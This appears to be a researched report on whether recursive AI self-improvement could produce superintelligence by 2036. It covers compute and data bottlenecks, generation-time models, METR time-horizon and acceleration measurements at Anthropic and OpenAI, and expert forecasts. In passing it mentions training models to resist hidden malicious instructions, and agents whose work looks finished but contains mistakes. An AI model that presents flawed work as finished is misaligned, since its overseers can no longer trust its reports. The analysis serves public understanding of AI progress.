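But the evidence comes from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the conclusions extrapolate the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion. Its statistical analysis of published models found hardly any sign that innovations change how performance improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested the question more directly, but the earlier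 study covered much larger models.

Dependence on scale could even help an explosion once it starts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a company with a larger computing budget can gain more ability from a scale-dependent innovation, even if that budget stays fixed. A company that stopped buying chips today would still have far more computing power than anyone had when the Transformer appeared. If its automated researchers found an equally important design, they could use it at that scale right away.

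Ho suspects such discoveries are hard, because otherwise people would already have made them. But he notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. If AI can produce better training data, that alone might make an explosion possible.

### What a model can practise on

AI can produce good training data for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It can write millions of problems, try each one many times and train on the solutions that pass. Checking a solution is usually much easier than finding it, so a model can learn even from problems it rarely solves. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way, since the rules determine who has won.

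Biology provides much slower feedback. To find out whether a drug works, researchers have to grow cells or treat patients and wait, and a medicine meant to slow ageing might take 60 years to test. In politics, a government usually tries a policy once, while many other things are changing, and people may disagree for decades about whether it worked. A model could practise on simulations of either field, but building an accurate simulation requires already understanding the field well.

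Superintelligence has to exceed people in nearly every field, so being superhuman at AI research is not enough. Whether the skill would carry over is the main question in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. (Transformer is a publication about AI and shares its name with the network design.)

Davidson expects progress in automated AI research to carry over to other fields. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more practice. A better learning algorithm must therefore be possible, and automated researchers might find it quickly. If a system could then learn AI research, law and drug discovery with little practice in each, a small number of human examples might be enough to teach it everything else.

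Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thinks a lack of data will slow even the automation of AI research. The work involves skills such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge behind these skills exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. Even then, he expects that gathering enough recordings would take months and learning how to use them would take longer. He thinks many such delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years.

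AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, but they can't immediately get more experts by spending more. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for AI models, including some that train them to resist hidden malicious instructions. That work requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and he says the number available to hire is limited. He warns that if companies expand too quickly, "you'll just produce slop".

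*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how progress could speed up in AI research without speeding up elsewhere. It distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. If better algorithms improve broad capabilities less and less because data in those areas is missing, a laboratory could have AI systems that are extraordinary at AI research but still mediocre at running a hospital.

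Even within AI research, AI may help most with work whose results are quick to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and least with new network designs. Amdahl's law applies here too, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows once the steps AI has sped up least take most of the time.

Some popular measures would miss this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an infinite METR time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task that METR tests. A system with such a horizon might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

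Humans are good evidence that a much more efficient learner can exist, but not that AI will find one soon. Transformer describes views ranging from world transformation within months of automated AI research to delays of five years, 20 years or more. If companies automate AI research in 2030, a five-year delay before the AI's abilities become general would still allow superintelligence by the end of 2036, but a 20-year delay would not.

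### Research that cannot run in parallel

Some research takes a long time however many researchers work on it. If a project needs 20 three-day experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, the experiments alone take 60 days. A million researchers could run other projects at the same time, but they couldn't finish this one in less than 60 days.

Faster thinking helps somewhat more than extra researchers, because it shortens the time between experiments, though not the experiments themselves. Extra researchers also lose time to duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, as in Davidson's earlier simulation, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 63 times as fast.

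### Generation time

Ord explains why generation time matters by comparing the feedback loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short for people to notice, but a step in AI research could last months or years.

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous rather than as a series of rounds, which is why capability can become infinite in a finite time in those models. Ord proves that with separate rounds, this happens only if two conditions hold. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the gains from all the rounds must add up without limit. Even enormous gains can't make capability infinite in a finite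 time if the rounds don't shorten fast enough.

The rounds can keep getting shorter and still add up to an unlimited amount of time. If they last 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th round taking 12 ÷ *n* months, their total length eventually exceeds any limit. Halving the length each time is more than fast enough to keep the total finite.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of the halving case in 1985. Suppose people need two years to double the speed of computers, and then AI takes over the work. The AI researchers run on those same computers, so each doubling lets them think twice as fast and finish the next one in half the time. The doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would be complete by month 48. The outcome changes if no round can take less than three months:

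| Doubling | Length without a floor | Finished in month | Length with a three-month floor | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 | 24 months | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 months | 36 | 12 months | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 | 6 months | 42 |
| 4th | 3 months | 45 | 3 months | 45 |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 | 3 months | 48 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 47.95 | 3 months | 63 |

With the floor, computers have doubled in speed only five times by month 48, so they are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. But they still become about a thousand times as fast by month 63, only 15 months later than without the floor. A three-month floor would therefore rule out the most extreme scenarios but do little to prevent superintelligence by 2036.

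Even with a minimum time per round, growth can be faster than exponential if each round multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, as in the earlier example with three-month generations.

Ord thinks each round of improvement very likely has a minimum length. A model might rewrite the tools it works with in seconds, but he doubts that this would lead far if the model itself stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He expects automation to shorten the rounds and growth to speed up until the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth might then continue at a steady but very fast rate and eventually level off.

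Ord doesn't think any of this makes the loop safe or slow. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated beyond that, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

### Training each generation from scratch

The rounds are long today partly because a company usually has to train a new network design from scratch. The old model's parameters don't fit the new design, and a training run can last months.

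Eth and Davidson considered whether AI could also shorten training. More efficient software can train the same model in less time, so each generation could arrive sooner than the last. They don't suggest that this could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a lower limit.

The company also has to choose between a faster run and a better model. Suppose a run takes 120 days and software becomes 16 times as efficient. The company can train a model as capable as the last one in 7.5 days, or spend the full 120 days and give the new model 16 times as much effective compute. It could also compromise, with a 30-day run and four times the effective compute. Shorter rounds therefore reduce how much the model can improve in each round.

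Retraining would matter less if most improvements came from post-training, which builds on an existing model. But if the decisive improvement is a new learning algorithm, as Davidson hopes, it may well require training from scratch.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Experiments inside AI companies could show how far labour can replace compute. A company could randomly give some research teams half as much computing and more AI assistants, then compare how much each team improves its models. If the teams with less computing kept up, compute would not be much of a bottleneck at that scale. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ. Companies could also publish how much computing they use each year for experiments and for running AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on the amount used to run AI researchers.

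Researchers could repeat the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers with much larger models to find out how strongly innovations depend on scale. They could also include newer training data and post-training, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

Davidson and Reed disagree about how many human examples a model needs in an unfamiliar field. Researchers could train successive models mainly on mathematics and code, then measure how many examples each one needs to become competent at a task such as planning laboratory experiments. The results would strongly support Davidson's view if the number fell steeply from one generation to the next, and Reed's if it barely changed.

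Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If AI does a growing share of the work but generation times stop falling, they are probably close to their minimum.

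## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The most direct estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, which developed the time horizon measure. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. AI writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, and staff guessed that the newest model made them 12 times as productive. But gains in tests tend to be larger than gains in a researcher's daily work, which in turn tend to be larger than gains in how fast the next model improves.

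### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that took them from one second to 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people took.

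A simple curve of this kind is:

probability of success = *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also fits how steeply each model's curve falls, but this version holds the steepness fixed. METR publishes an 80% horizon too, which on this curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

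Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists how the horizon has risen:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and fitted three periods:

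| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Tadepalli's model uses the middle figure, and some forecasters extend such trends to 2028. A correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months.

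However, increasing task length by the same multiple does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise in time horizons from GPT-4 to o1 fell in this range. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours is more impressive, if the 12-hour figure is right.

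METR's confidence interval for the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 fails half the time runs from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can't do to locate that point, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the set. In May 2026, METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and said that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with its existing tasks.

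*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, from 20 November 2026, examines the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

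The older tasks hardly tested judgement. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every one of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. A model that can finish a 12-hour programming task is still more useful to an AI laboratory than one that manages four minutes, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. But a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a researcher can hand over the next 12 hours of work.

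### What agents do inside the laboratories

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's research work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that people supervise only at a high level. The share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on how well AI judges its own contribution.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents logged 3.1 hours of work for every hour of human labour. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports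 that people still had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI followed up in November with OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report subtitled "The jagged frontier". It estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

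Agents in October did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long, so the length of task at which they reach a given, fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that some of the change may come from researchers delegating different tasks. Success also varies widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

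The writer Ramez Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the same data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

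Part of this gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR times generally skilled people, while an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, a gap of three or four times remains. OpenAI also estimates task lengths instead of timing someone. If some "ten-minute" tasks really take two hours, agents will fail more of the supposedly short ones, which lowers the 80% horizon in particular. Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and broken tools, but errors in task length could still exaggerate the gap.

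Even so, his main point is right. Real research requests are messier than test tasks, and an agent that fails one short task in five needs regular checking.

The researchers value the agents despite these failures. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth at least as much as 100 without them, each person does at least about 1.7 times as much with agents. But this estimate is based on guesses about a hypothetical trade rather than on measured output.

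OpenAI's specialists still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some pretraining researchers said they had worked out ideas with the coding agent Codex, and one credited it with important insights. Staff think they are still better than AI at choosing what to study, though one was not at all confident that this would last.

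### Why 80% of the code does not make research five times faster

If AI writes 80% of the code, people have only a fifth as much to write. But research speeds up less than fivefold, because researchers also do work other than coding and have to check what the AI writes.

Suppose a researcher spends 30% of their time writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI does 80% of the coding, the researcher's coding time falls from 30% of the original total to 6%. The whole job then takes 70% + 6% = 76% as long as before, which makes it about 1.3 times as fast. If checking the AI's code uses up half of the time saved, the job takes 88% as long, and the speed-up falls to about 1.1 times.

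| Share of time spent writing code | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up if checking takes half the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.25 times |
| 100% | 5 times | 1.7 times |

The shares are invented, but the calculation shows how little we can infer from the headline figure. The calculation could also understate the speedup, because the table leaves out the value of extra tests and tools that researchers would never have had time for without AI. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more lines do not necessarily mean more research.

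### Trials and tests by outsiders

A controlled trial measures how long the work takes, which avoids the problem of counting code. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers worked on software they already knew, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Early-2025 models slowed them down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers believed that AI had made them faster.

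The result no longer reflects current tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI accelerates developers. Comparing work with and without AI has also become harder, because many developers no longer want to work without it. If they withhold the tasks where AI helps most from a trial, the trial will underestimate its benefit.

The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at answering them accurately.

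METR has also compared AI with people by cost. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

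Making training 1% faster takes people about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on an already highly optimised record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Spending $10,000 on people at the rate above would make training about 4% faster. METR's estimates of the models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so the best of these models were worth using for small improvements but not for a sustained research effort. METR calls the estimate of human costs very uncertain, and newer models may do much better.

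The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be added to the project, but many were not very original. OpenAI's agents also struggle with the less clearly defined parts of research, such as judgement and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

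### Whether progress itself has sped up

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, looked at how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic tracks this with its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

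METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is far below the 12-fold gain staff guessed in informal Slack polls. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. People still led most of the work, with AI assisting.

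Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

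The acceleration has other possible explanations. Naam argues that Anthropic partly caught up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR itself says that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also says that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

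OpenAI's data show a smaller change. On its internal version of the same index, its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two companies may have measured different things, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In later documents, it gave higher estimates of the speed-up, at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher still because it includes unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi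 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. The best estimate is close enough to two that the evidence doesn't settle whether it has.

### When acceleration sustains itself

The pace of progress could double once without leading to an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, examines whether AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. The paper calls this "self-sustaining acceleration". It avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for full automation. Anthropic's faster pace does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because the company was also using increasing amounts of computing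 power.

The paper breaks the loop into three links that researchers can measure separately. Acceleration sustains itself if their product is above 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

The return to research corresponds to *r*. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so this link equals 1. For the last link, they estimate from past data on training compute and Epoch AI's index that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

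The middle link is the hardest to measure. With a return of 1, the pace holds steady only if each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort. An extra 4.5 points on the index must therefore double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. The paper estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

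At 9%, a doubling of efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive. Assuming that twice the research effort gives twice the pace, the next doubling then takes about a third longer than the last, so even with the loop, progress would slow without more people and chips. The paper also finds that the gain per point has been rising recently, so the loop could cross the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues likewise think newer systems are probably approaching it.

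The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and counting this would push the threshold back up. The 9% figure also rests on self-reports, which METR's trial showed can be badly wrong. In METR's notes on the paper, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

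AI companies could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and his co-authors most want to know how fast software efficiency is growing, how companies divide their research budgets among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024 and for randomised trials that measure how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity.

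An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, adding automated researchers would probably not help much either until the company had more chips.

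## Forecasts of when superintelligence could arrive

Few people have forecast when superintelligence will arrive. Most forecasts are about AGI or about AI that takes over programming, so anyone estimating whether superintelligence will arrive by 2036 has to add an estimate of how long the takeoff would last.

The forecasters also have different interests. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, publishes the most detailed forecasts and argues publicly for slowing AI down. The heads of AI companies see unpublished results, but they benefit when investors and recruits believe powerful AI is close. Chan and colleagues' paper has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic.

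Surveys have fewer conflicts of interest, but their results depend on who answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. These researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the institute's newest dates for AGI. Anyone can make a forecast on the website Metaculus, but its AI questions probably attract people who already take the subject seriously.

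| Milestone and definition | Forecast | Forecaster and date | What it leaves open about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder: an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | When AI can also direct research, and how long takeoff lasts |
| Full automation of AI research | Median end of 2028 | Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Whether progress then accelerates |
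| AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if a recent trend continues | Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Whether AI can do the rest of a researcher's job |
| Superintelligence: AI beats the best people by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task | Median about 2036 | Lifland, early 2026 | Whether it could outperform a whole research field |
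| AGI: AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | The length of the takeoff |
| Human-level machine intelligence: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | How far beyond people the machines would be |
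| "Weakly general" AI: one system passes several language tests and learns an old video game | August 2028 | Metaculus, July 2026 | Nearly everything, since the bar is so low |
| First general AI: the tests also include a long conversation with expert judges and assembling a model car | October 2032 | Metaculus, July 2026 | The length of the takeoff |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Their median date of 2050 applies only if it does, so they give AGI roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, rather than 50%.

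Metaculus also has a question about the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence. That period starts well below human level, so it covers much more than a takeoff from human-level AI.

Statements by company heads are usually less precise. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That would be a very capable AGI, but "almost all humans" leaves out the best experts, whom a superintelligence must far exceed. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in a 2024 essay that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though he added that it could take longer. Three thousand days from then would be late 2032. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target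 rather than a forecast.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because newly tested models had continued the fast growth METR had measured in time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

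That threshold is largely a guess, so AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed of programmers without AI, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

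| Speed-up of programmers today | Months until a 20-fold speed-up | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| 2 times, Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 times, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 | Spring 2029 |

The starting point matters little because the assumed growth is so fast. If the extra speed doubled every ten months instead of every five, each wait would be twice as long.

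A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three give similar dates. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident as a result. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement between separate research groups would be stronger evidence. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts still differ by about as much as before, which concerns them both.

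The update also allows for the time it takes to train a new model with each improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It clarifies that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so they don't cover scenarios where governments or companies slow down.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2026), recorded before the April update, Lifland gave median dates of 2032 for an automated coder, 2035 for AI that at least matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and 2036 for superintelligence. The later changes probably moved the superintelligence date earlier too, perhaps to 2034 or 2035. His median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, but he gave about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

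These dates can be consistent even though 2032 plus two years is 2034, not 2036. When both estimates have a long tail of late outcomes, the median of their sum can be later than the sum of their medians. Suppose an automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2045, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow after one, two or ten years. The medians are 2032 and two years, which add up to 2034. But the nine possible dates for superintelligence run from 2029 to 2055, and the middle one is 2038, four years later.

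The project also grades AI 2027 against events. It estimates that progress is moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from its April estimate of about 65%. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, it estimates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's largest measured error was overestimating public attention to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government also brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but the forecasters have seen no sign of this. The scenario was more accurate about China's lag behind the United States, which it put at about six months. Epoch AI's index suggests about seven.

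Part of the grade depends on the forecasters' own estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and they have since revised those estimates. The scenario's central claim remains untested because its progression from automated coding to superintelligence doesn't begin until 2027.

Chan and colleagues base their date of mid-2028 on one trend, the growth of METR's time horizon. If it keeps growing as fast as it has since 2024, tasks lasting several months will come within reach. The conclusion would still hold if growth were slightly slower. If Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time in February 2026, a doubling every four months would bring the horizon to about 1,500 hours by June 2028, or nine months of full-time work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be about 190 hours, or little more than a month.

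Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the longest tasks METR has tested, and those tasks mostly don't test research judgement. The extrapolation is therefore better evidence for heavy automation of research by 2028 than for full automation, and it doesn't show how fast progress would be afterwards.

### Why experts differ by decades

Part of the disagreement comes from how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For tasks, the combined answers gave a 25% chance by 2032 and a 50% chance by 2047. For occupations, according to AI Impacts, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, someone suspects that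 the researchers didn't think carefully about the question.

Forecasts also depend on the method used. In a 2023 review, Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI that would transform the world. The combined median was 2089 for forecasts from explicit models and 2045 for those based mainly on people's judgement. Some of the models are based on how often ambitious research goals succeed, and others on estimates of how much computing a brain-like system would need. Extending METR's curve instead can give year-long tasks within a few years, because the curve leaves out power stations, missing data and the large share of the economy that AI has hardly touched.

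Extending a trend works best while its causes stay the same. Lifland expects growth in computing and research staff to slow greatly in the 2030s, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take much longer. This is why his forecasts have long tails. The AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025 he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

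People who agree about everything before takeoff can still disagree about how long takeoff will last, because it could take months or decades depending on the returns to research. AI Impacts asked researchers about an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. In the 2022 edition of the survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level AI. Many researchers therefore take a feedback loop seriously but expect human-level AI to arrive too late for superintelligence by 2036.

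Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from the experts' uncertainty about their own answers, so the range of dates would be wide even if the experts agreed. Nearly all the forecasts were for much slower progress than AI companies suggest when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

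### How earlier forecasts fared

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the century. Vinge's deadline of 2023 has also passed. Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. He was wrong, at least if the comparison covers every kind of intellectual work, because current systems still lack abilities such as continual learning.

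Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) makes the case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, although Bostrom himself gave less than even odds of it by 2033. He estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and that computers would reach the upper figure between 2015 and 2024. The largest computers did so within that period. Superintelligence did not follow, so hardware was evidently not sufficient by itself, but the 2033 deadline is still seven years away.

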